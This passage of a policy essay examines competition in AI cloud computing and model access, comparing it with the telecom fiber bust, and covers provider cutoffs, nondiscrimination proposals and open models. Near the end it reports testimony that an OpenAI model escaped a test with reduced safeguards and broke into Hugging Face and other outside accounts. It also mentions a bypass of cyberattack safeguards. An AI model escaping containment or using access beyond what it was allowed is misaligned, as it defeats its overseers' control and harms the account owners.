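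Technology may solve part of the problem without any rule. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving software between clouds. In the earlier example, an agent that cut the cost of rewriting the software from $450,000 to $50,000 would save the customer $400,000, while abolishing the exit fee would save $25,000.

### The case for leaving the market alone

Opponents of regulation can point to rapid growth and heavy investment. Epoch reports that the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and that the industry's total spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Monopolists usually restrict supply to keep prices up, but the hyperscalers are spending most of their operating profits to expand it. The recent price increase seems to result more from surging demand than from companies withholding supply.

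The telephone record also supports caution about forced sharing. Rules that made incumbents lease their lines to competitors did the least harm when they applied to copper wires built long before. Almost all AI compute is new, so it is more like the fiber that the FCC exempted in 2003. A company that had to share its newest chips at a regulated price would probably buy fewer of them.

Another argument is that large firms speed up progress in AI. They can pay for huge data centers with profits from advertising, retail or software, and a company that designs chips and models together can improve both. Some of this is surely right, but OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers while renting nearly all of their compute, so a developer needs access to many chips more than it needs to own them. The two companies also raised billions from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and a separation law that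 banned such investments might have slowed them. Whether faster progress is desirable is a separate question, though most people on either side of the competition debate assume it is.

Supporters of the large companies also worry about China. Ramzanali counters that an inefficient cloud market would weaken American AI. Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's compute and five American companies own 71 percent, so rules on data transfer are unlikely to change the balance much either way. Breaking up the cloud companies during a building boom is riskier, because nobody knows how much of the investment depends on their current structure.

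These objections are strongest against leasing duties and limits on holdings, which would directly reduce the return on new chips. They are much weaker against the European rules on exit fees or a ban on Microsoft's licensing surcharge. Those measures cost the cloud companies some revenue, but the companies can still build as much as they like and use their chips as they choose.

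## The fiber bust of 2000 to 2002 and the AI building boom

Telecom companies built eagerly in the late 1990s, but demand fell short of their forecasts. Many of the companies went bankrupt, and larger ones bought much of what was left. The AI industry is now building heavily too, and opponents of new rules for AI cite this as a reason not to adopt them.

### How telecom companies built too much

The 1996 Act was meant to let new companies into every telephone market, and investors were eager to fund their networks. Entrants in local service reported investing $55 billion from 1996 through 2000, while other companies laid fiber between cities to carry internet traffic.

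Economides traces the crash to companies' expectation that internet traffic would keep growing by 400 percent a year. In 2000 and 2001 it grew by only about 100 percent a year. Over two years, the expected rate would have multiplied traffic by 25, but the actual rate multiplied it by about four, so a network built for the forecast would have been about 16 percent full.

Estimates from the time often put the share of long-distance fiber in use even lower, below 5 percent. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging is the main expense and it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. But new equipment was sending more signals down each strand, so capacity could keep growing after the digging stopped.

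Companies also built more than their customers needed because they hoped to win market share. If five companies each build enough for 30 percent of a market, they have built for 150 percent of it, even if they forecast its size correctly. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, so the sellers themselves financed some of the orders that seemed to confirm demand.

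The Nasdaq fell nearly 80 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, three entrants that sold DSL over leased telephone lines, all went bankrupt in 2001. Global Crossing, which owned fiber on several continents, followed in January 2002. WorldCom, the owner of MCI, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with more than $100 billion in reported assets, the largest American bankruptcy until then. It had inflated its profits by recording ordinary expenses as investments.

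### From bankruptcies to mergers

Suppose a network cost $1 billion to build, of which the owner borrowed $800 million at 10 percent. It brings in $120 million a year and costs $70 million to run, which leaves $50 million to pay $80 million in interest. The owner goes bankrupt even though the network brings in more than it costs to run. An outside investor who wants a 15 percent return can pay up to $333 million for it. A company that already has a network on the same route can share staff and equipment, run the new one for $40 million a year, and pay up to $533 million for the same return.

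An established company with enough cash can therefore usually outbid an outsider. Whoever wins has paid much less for the network than it cost to build, and can cut prices and push competitors that still owe the full cost of their own networks toward bankruptcy.

Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, notes that the fiber company Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors. Global Crossing sold a majority stake to a Singapore company for $250 million, but Level 3 bought Global Crossing too in 2011. WorldCom took back the MCI name and left bankruptcy in 2004 with most of its debt gone. Competitors feared it would be formidable, according to Economides, but Verizon bought it less than two years later.

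Regulators were stricter before the crash. In 2000 the Justice Department and the European Union stopped WorldCom from buying Sprint, while in 2005 American officials let the Bell companies buy AT&T and MCI. The comparison isn't exact, because WorldCom and Sprint competed directly in long distance, but the weakness of AT&T and MCI helped the case for approval.

The bust explains only part of the concentration that followed the Act. The mergers that reduced eight large local telephone companies to four had all closed by June 2000, and most of the companies had planned them during the market boom. The bust mattered more for AT&T and MCI, though the end of cheap leasing also hurt them.

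### Spending and promises in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. That is a little over 2 percent of American output, although some of the building is abroad. Railroad construction peaked at nearly 5 percent of output in the early 1870s (Fortune, 2026).

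Ramzanali told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that trillions of dollars of investment were chasing tens of billions in revenue. That revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic alone had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At an annual rate, that is $68 billion.

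Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over two decades, the payments would be about $45 billion a year, which looks manageable, but they may not be even, and Anthropic has other costs.

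The greater risk is that Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its cloud providers. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can cut back or leave with little notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, while its October filing listed at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, much of which it owes whether or not it uses the computers. Its customers therefore have much the same free option as the telephone entrants had, although Anthropic is trying to move them to longer contracts.

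### Who is lending the money

Some of Anthropic's funding comes from its suppliers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon also offered a line of credit that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity, and it may invest up to $5 billion more. Anthropic is one of Amazon's largest cloud customers, so some of this money may return to Amazon as sales.

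The Institute for New Economic Thinking compares such circular deals with those of the late 1990s. They are similar, but supplier financing is most misleading when the borrower has no other way to pay. Many of the companies that borrowed from Lucent had few customers, whereas Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue came mostly from customers who use its models.

Outside lenders are becoming involved too. In June 2026 the newsletter Augment Pulse described a deal of about $36 billion in which a company set up for the purpose would borrow money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, would protect some lenders if the chips lost too much value. The arrangement would reportedly keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. At the time, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

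Ramzanali wants Congress to investigate this kind of financing before a crash. The Senate Commerce Committee held hearings on telecom companies' finances in 2001 and 2002, after investors had lost their money. He thinks the danger is more like the 2008 financial crisis than the dot-com crash, because the sums are larger and the loans are more intertwined.

That comparison may go too far, since large technology companies have paid for much of the building out of profits. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), thought the companies were well insulated and that the danger depended on how much risk investors and suppliers took. But that protection is weakening. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (October 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, described cloud companies spending more cash than their businesses brought in. An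 investigation would be useful even if Ramzanali is wrong about 2008, because outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the losses.

### What a bust would leave behind

Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, argues that railroads, electricity and telecom followed the same pattern. Investors lost money and a few companies ended up with the infrastructure, but society still gained, because the infrastructure lasted for decades and its owners could not capture most of the value others created with it. Much of the fiber from the 1990s is still in use. He expects AI to break the pattern for two reasons.

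By one estimate, AI chips have a useful life of only one to three years, so a newcomer who bought a failed company's chips would be competing against firms with much better ones.

The owners of AI infrastructure can also capture more of the value. A telephone company charged failing and successful startups the same price for capacity, could not easily see which online businesses were doing well, and could not compete with most of them. A company that sells access to an AI model charges by use, can see patterns in what its customers do, and may sell competing applications. Kshirsagar adds that even if this lets the owners recover their costs and so prevents a bust, the gains would go to fewer people.

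The pricing argument is the weakest part. Electric utilities also charge by use, and a customer who makes a large profit from an AI model's answer pays no more for it than a student does. Kshirsagar replies that regulators limited utilities' prices while nobody limits AI prices, but competition can limit them. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

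He also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as junior partners of Microsoft and Amazon. That description fit better when each relied mainly on one cloud company, but both now rent from several. His concern about companies that can watch their customers and compete with them is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on high prices.

### How long do AI chips last?

| Asset | Working life | Use to a later buyer |
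|---|---|---|
| Fiber in the ground | Decades | Works with new equipment at each end |
| Lasers and routers on a fiber network | Several years | Usually needs replacing |
| AI chips | One to three years according to Kshirsagar, about five or six in company accounts | Useful as long as rent covers running costs |
| Data center buildings and power connections | Decades | Can house new chips |

Fiber networks and AI data centers both combine parts that last with parts that go out of date quickly, but in different proportions. Most of the cost of a fiber route was in the trench and the glass, which last, while most of the cost of an AI data center is in chips and other computing equipment, which go out of date quickly.

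In 2025 Google and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over up to six years, and Meta used five and a half. Amazon had just cut its period from six years to five for some equipment because AI was speeding up technical change. A company that owns $100 billion of chips records a cost of $16.7 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, but $33.3 billion a year over three. The companies choose these periods themselves and look more profitable with longer ones, so their accounts are weak evidence against Kshirsagar.

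Rental prices are better evidence. The price of renting an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. But rents rose again during the shortage of 2026, and the Memphis data center that Anthropic agreed to rent in full had opened in 2024. In the current market, a useful life of one year for a chip is clearly too short, and three years looks short too.

Kshirsagar could answer that prices during a shortage are a poor guide to prices after a crash. Suppose an old chip costs 30 cents an hour to run, and its rent falls from $2 an hour to 60 cents. It still earns 30 cents an hour after running costs, or about $2,600 a year. A buyer who expects two more years of those earnings and wants a 15 percent return could pay about $4,300 for a chip that originally cost $30,000. Old chips would therefore keep some value, though they would sell cheaply, as fiber did.

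The value of older AI chips also depends on how much electricity is available. Suppose a new chip does four times the work of an old one and uses twice the power. A data center that can't get more power doubles its output by replacing its old chips, so it has reason to scrap them early. After a crash, power would probably be easier to get, and the old chips could stay in use longer. They might not be good enough to train the most advanced models, but they could run existing ones.

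Buildings and power connections are more like fiber because they outlast several generations of chips. They would be most valuable to companies that could afford to fill them with new chips, which might help the largest companies most.

### Demand still exceeds supply

The best evidence against an imminent bust is the high price of short-term compute. Anthropic spent $5 billion on it in the third quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If data centers were empty, their owners would offer discounts to fill them.

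Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. 钛媒体 reports that customers were lining up for cloud computing and that order books extended into 2028. In 2001, by contrast, most of the new fiber was unused.

But demand was growing rapidly in the late 1990s too, and the fiber companies' mistake was to assume that it would keep growing at the same rate. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. If it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would be almost 22 times as large after two years. At 20 percent a quarter, which still more than doubles revenue every year, it would be about four times as large. A company that ordered data centers for the first outcome and got the second would have made almost the same mistake. Anthropic has told investors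 that it expects its growth to slow.

A long order book is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the orders come from a few AI developers whose ability to pay depends on customers who can leave.

### Who would own the assets after a crash

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that an AI bust like those of the railroads could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railroad ownership became very concentrated after the panic of 1873. Kshirsagar notes that seven groups controlled two thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s. The telecom bust gives Wheeler's warning some support, but the outcome for AI depends partly on who holds the debt.

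If Microsoft or Google has paid for a data center from its profits, a crash hurts its shareholders but the company keeps the building. If a neocloud has borrowed the money, its lenders may sell the chips, or they may cancel some of the debt and keep the company running, as Cumulus's lenders did. A neocloud with less debt could become a stronger competitor, as people expected of MCI.

A supplier that is also a lender can, for example, accept shares instead of repayment. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" hold most of its nonvoting shares, so they can't use those shares to control the company. That protection would matter less in bankruptcy, where creditors usually have more power than shareholders.

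The government could also absorb some of the losses. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after public criticism. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that AI companies are not like banks, whose collapse can bring down the rest of the financial system. A rescue might save suppliers and jobs, but it would tend to leave the existing owners in place.

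Kshirsagar expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have enough cash to keep buying new chips after a crash. That list now looks too short, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. However, a crash severe enough to bankrupt several neoclouds would probably hurt Anthropic too.

Merger review could stop the largest companies from buying failed competitors, but the federal merger guidelines make an exception for failing companies. To qualify, a company must be unable to pay its debts or reorganize in bankruptcy, and must have tried in good faith to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition. AT&T and MCI would not have met this test in 2005, because AT&T could still pay its debts and MCI had already reorganized. Officials approved the mergers anyway, so a strict test is of limited use if they also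 accept a company's general weakness as a reason to approve a merger.

Small purchases are harder to stop. If a company with 25 percent of the world's compute buys five companies with 1 percent each, the HHI rises by 270 points in total. But each purchase adds fewer than 60 points, below the 100-point increase that the guidelines treat as significant, so reviewers would have to consider the purchases together to see the problem. They also have less time to review bankruptcy sales, which have an initial waiting period of 15 days, half the usual time. Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, argue that antitrust enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. It would be especially hard to separate chips and staff once a buyer had combined them with its own.

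Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be harder for another company to absorb, because buying the developer would not let it take back the copies already in use. Kshirsagar thinks these models could be the asset that later innovators build on after a bust. Running them would still require hardware, but a crash would make older chips cheap.

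## Access to AI models

In June 2025 Anthropic told Windsurf, a startup that sold an AI coding tool, that within days it would lose most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models. A month earlier, news outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it was both Windsurf's supplier and its competitor, as the Bell companies had been to MCI.

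Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The shortage was probably real and would explain why Anthropic had to turn a customer away, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf, which said it had always been willing to pay.

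OpenAI never completed its purchase of the coding company Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest (Ramzanali and Rajan, *AI Neutrality*, 2026). By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was based on Claude.

Other cutoffs followed. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before release. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which was using Claude through another coding tool, Cursor. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, later bought Cursor, and on August 28, 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor too, and proposed November 12 as the end date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Elon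 Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Cursor was better prepared than Windsurf had been, with about eleven weeks' notice. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, it had also been offering Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceX's AI business, since July.

### What a nondiscrimination rule would change

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build "a competing product or service," which could cover almost any coding tool. Google's and OpenAI's terms mention only competing models, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

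Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law that would override such terms. It borrows from the Communications Act of 1934 and would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions. States have extended rules like this to new technologies before. Ramzanali told the Senate that Connecticut applied its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone."

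| What the model provider does | Under the draft law |
|---|---|
| Charges more for a faster service that anyone can buy | Allowed |
| Lowers every similar customer's limits in a shortage | Allowed |
| Gives scarce computing power to a startup it has invested in | Forbidden |
| Sells its own coding tool | Allowed |
| Uses a customer's private business information to compete with it | Forbidden |
| Charges customers for using a second company's models | Forbidden |
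| Refuses a company on a U.S. sanctions list | Allowed |
| Cuts off a startup because a competitor may buy it | Forbidden, according to Ramzanali and Rajan |

The last row is less certain than they suggest. Anthropic could argue that a startup about to join OpenAI is not in the same situation as an independent one. The draft explicitly covers customers with ties to the provider, such as an investment, but doesn't mention those with ties to a competitor. If Congress wants to protect startups in Windsurf's position, it should say so in the text.

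The draft law avoids the worst problem of the telephone leasing rules, because regulators would not have to calculate a price. But it would give a company some reason to keep its best model for its own applications, since the ban on discriminating between customers would not affect a provider that has no outside customers.

No such access rule is in force for AI models. Brookings expects little help from American antitrust law, which generally does not require even a monopolist to deal with its competitors. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

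### Worse service at the same price

Everyone can see when a provider cuts off a customer. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, worry more about methods that leave the price list unchanged. (Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.)

Suppose a coding tool sends a model 50 requests, one after another, to finish a task. If the model owner's tool gets each answer in 3 seconds, the task takes two and a half minutes. If a rival's tool waits 4 seconds for each answer, its customers wait 50 seconds longer on every task. The owner could also lower the rival's usage limits, let it send less text at a time, or give it new features months late. When an AI assistant chooses which outside service to use, its owner can steer it toward the owner's own products.

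All of these are hard to prove because each has an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of chips or a safety precaution. The owner may also prefer to keep a rival weak rather than drive it out of business, since it will keep paying for access.

There is one reported case of hidden degradation. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) says that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June, it secretly weakened the model's answers for people it detected doing research on language models. After a backlash, the company kept the restriction but began telling users when it applied. Ng criticizes the policy, but if his account is right, customers were paying for a more capable model than they received.

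Besanson and Celani propose three duties for model owners, which they call Neutral Inference. An owner could not give its own applications materially better service than it gives similar outside customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. When its assistant chose among services, the owner would have to record which ones were eligible, which one the assistant chose, and whether a business deal influenced the choice. The owner would also have to offer similar buyers fair terms and settle disputes quickly.

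The duties would apply only to a provider that customers would find hard to replace, that competes with those customers, and that can give them worse service. An auditor would compare the service the provider gives its own applications with the service it gives outside ones. The provider would have to explain any gap of more than 15 percent in the slowest response times or in refused requests that lasted over a seven-day window. This resembles the British requirement that BT serve rivals as quickly as its own retail business. But an AI company's own application often adds stored answers, search or special instructions, so an auditor may struggle to tell a better product from better access.

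### When exclusion pays

Suppose a model owner earns $8 a month in access fees for each customer of a rival's coding tool, and $20 a month for each customer of its own tool. If it gives the rival worse service, it loses $8 for each customer who leaves the rival's tool but gains $20 for each one who switches to its own. The owner earns more overall if more than 40 percent of the customers who leave switch to its tool. The rest might choose a tool that runs on another company's model.

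Estimates of Claude Code's market share fall on both sides of that hypothetical threshold. Brookings cites figures in which Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares that total a little over 70 percent. If Cursor's customers left and switched to other products in proportion to those shares, about a third would choose Claude Code, too few for exclusion to be profitable. But Besanson (2026), in a follow-up also titled *The Inference Bottleneck*, puts Claude Code's share at 54 percent, which would make exclusion profitable.

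The follow-up turns this tradeoff into a formal model. One company owns the AI model and sells an application, and several identical rivals buy access from it. An application's quality depends partly on the service it gets from the model owner and partly on its developer's own effort. The owner chooses how much better to serve its own application:

gap = (1/γ) × {α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × ρ × η / q}

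Here α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the owner's profit margin on its application, S is the market share of the owner's application, and s is the market share of each rival's. The access price is p, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, η measures how strongly entry depends on good service, q is the service rivals receive, and γ is the cost of good service. The first part inside the braces is the profit from winning customers, and the second is the access fees lost when rivals stay away. Discrimination is profitable when the first part is larger, so the owner has more reason to discriminate when application profits are high and less when access fees are high.

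| Company | Estimated gap (service quality runs from 0 to 1) | Besanson's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.27 | Strongest incentive |
| OpenAI | 0.20 | Strong incentive |
| Microsoft | None given | Able to steer customers, but now offers Claude alongside OpenAI's models |
| Anthropic, consumer products | 0.02 | Weak incentive, since about 80 percent of revenue comes from businesses and developers |
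| Anthropic, coding tools | None given | Worth monitoring |

The estimates for Google and OpenAI don't follow from the formula. For Google, Besanson assumes 20 rivals and sets γ at 1, α at 0.8 and m at 0.4. With 20 rivals, the part of the formula that depends on market shares cannot exceed about 0.26, so the gap is at most 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.26, or about 0.08, even before subtracting the lost fees. The ranking may still be sensible, because Google owns the most products that could benefit, but it depends more on Besanson's judgment than on the mathematics. He describes the numbers as a comparison of risks, not as measurements.

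As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested the central prediction that AI companies serve their own applications better than other companies' applications. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a company's own product and through its paid interface at the same time of day, for months. He also warns against reading too much into complaints. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers said that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and an ordinary shortage of computing power could have looked the same from outside.

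The analysis also leaves out competition between owners of AI models, which may be application developers' main protection. Software that lets developers switch easily between models weakens the owners' incentive to discriminate against them.

### Can the market support several model makers?

Lawrence thought it could, for the same reason he expected several wireless carriers to survive. He worried more that model owners could control applications through app stores and restrictive licenses, much as AT&T had controlled telephone equipment. He suggested that a standard interface might help.

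Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a fuller case in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, beginning with the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion, while answering users' requests cost OpenAI perhaps $5 billion a year and brought in more than $13 billion. On those figures, one company could serve the market for $6 billion and two could serve it for $7 billion, or 17 percent more. This still meets the formal test for a natural monopoly, despite the essay's title, but the extra cost is far smaller than the 83 percent in the hypothetical telephone town. The comparison somewhat understates the extra cost for AI, because the $1 billion leaves out most of the research behind the model.

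Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that followers catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, copying a $100 million model six months later would still cost about $60 million. Followers save more by settling for a slightly weaker model, since small gains in ability take large increases in computing power. That helps a startup only if its customers will accept the second-best model.

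Network effects also look weaker than they did. Lawrence expected popular models to learn from their users and so attract more users. Since late 2024, however, companies have improved their models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. This training depends more on well-designed problems than on a large number of users.

The market is concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan cite 2025 figures that give Anthropic 40 percent of business spending on model access, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. These shares produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of at least 2,834. But OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, so a large share has not been secure. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025.

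Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now and especially oppose regulating prices and quality. They argue that companies need some market power to make expensive research worthwhile, and that competitors who follow them soon erode that power. Defenders of the Bell System made a similar argument about Bell Labs. Lawrence reports that after the breakup the industry produced more, and more varied, patents, and that Bell Labs produced no fewer high-quality ones.

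Their essay is convincing about price regulation, but it deliberately excludes companies that own both a model and applications. So it does not address Windsurf's complaint, which was about losing access, not price.

### Open models as rival networks

Open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to a rival network, because nobody can cut off a startup that has already downloaded one. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these models are about six months behind the best closed ones. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind.

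That is close enough for many purposes. Brookings quotes an investor at the venture capital firm a16z who estimated an 80 percent chance that a startup seeking the firm's money was using a Chinese open model. In-house developers at established companies use these models much less.

Open models limit what the owner of a closed model can charge for tasks that open models do nearly as well. They are less help to a company that loses access to a closed model it needs for the most demanding work. Suppose an open model can handle 80 percent of a coding tool's requests. If customers chose the tool for the other 20 percent, losing access to the best closed model could still ruin the tool's business. Similarly, satellite television competed with cable for most viewers, but not for those in Philadelphia who wanted to watch the local teams.

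Open models are also less dependable than rival networks. DirecTV had a business reason to keep its satellites running, whereas a company that gives its models away can decide to stop. Users would keep the models they had, but those would soon fall behind. Some open models, including Meta's Llama, have licenses that restrict certain users. People who use open models also still need chips, which many of them must rent from the cloud companies.

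The gap is also wider than comparisons of public models suggest, because companies hold back some of their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Besanson estimates that the best model Anthropic sold to everyone was 25 to 40 percent less capable than Mythos Preview in cybersecurity.

### When a provider should refuse

Telephone companies mostly carry their customers' words without knowing what they are, but an AI model, as Lawrence points out, produces the content itself. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, its provider would be doing part of the work, so providers need a right to refuse that common carriers do not have.

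Ramzanali and Rajan intend to preserve this right, but their sample text says that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious or illegal activity, when it should say that nothing in the law prevents a provider from doing so. A drafter could easily fix this. It is harder to tell whether a provider is responding to a real danger or using one as an excuse for a commercial decision.

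Ng accepts Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 for hacking or biological weapons but objects to its limits on building competing language models. He thinks the company used safety as a reason to hinder rivals. Anthropic argued that helping others advance AI was unsafe. The company could have had both motives, and an outsider can't easily tell which one was decisive.

AT&T once claimed that outside devices would harm its network, which raised the same difficulty. Regulators eventually resolved it with published technical standards. A model provider could publish its reasons for refusing service, apply them to its own applications, and tell customers when it has restricted them. Full disclosure would help attackers get around the limits, so some details might have to go to an independent auditor instead of the public. Standards for AI would also have to change more often than the standard for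 a telephone jack.

For models that companies hold back, Besanson adds a fourth duty to Neutral Inference. A provider would have to publish its reason for restricting access, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and explain what would lead to a wider release. He thinks Anthropic met these conditions with Mythos Preview, partly because the program's partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. But the program excluded about 95 percent of paying customers. A small security company competing with one of the partners was at a disadvantage even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere.

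### Are a few owners easier to oversee?

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign nationals it employed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said its only option was to turn the models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order 18 days later.

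One order to one company stopped two of the world's most advanced models. No order could have stopped a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. But the order also cut off every lawful user, and Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's concern. Ng thinks the episode will push other countries to develop their own models, which would leave more owners to oversee.

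Lawrence uses telephony to argue that competition and security are compatible. The three large mobile carriers together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement for call records, locations and wiretaps, and smaller carriers receive them too. Congress defined what officials may request and when they need a judge's approval, and the carriers built departments to respond. Setting up this system took money and decades of legislation but did not require a monopoly.

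His example has since become less reassuring. Ramzanali told the Senate that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had breached at least eight American carriers, starting in 2021. The group reached the carriers' wiretap systems and intercepted calls and texts of Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris during the 2024 campaign. Having more carriers gave hackers more places to break in, but a monopoly would also have needed a wiretap system, and a single breach could have exposed every customer in the country.

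Wiretaps are also a limited guide to AI because they usually help police investigate someone they already suspect, while an AI provider has to notice a dangerous request and stop it within seconds. Large providers have more staff and money for this, but they can still lose control of their models. Ramzanali testified that, in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test in which the company had deliberately reduced its safeguards, and broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face and at least four other outside accounts.

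The claim that fewer owners are easier to oversee is therefore strongest as an argument against open release. It does little to support having one or two closed providers instead of five, since the government can send the same order to five companies. It is also a very weak objection to a nondiscrimination rule, which would increase the number of companies that use advanced models but not the number that own them.

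Ramzanali wants government agencies to test both open and closed models before release. He does not want them to ban open models, which he says help researchers and people defending against cyberattacks. If testers found a serious danger, a closed provider could add safeguards or limit who used the model. The developer of an open model would have fewer options and would have to use them before release.
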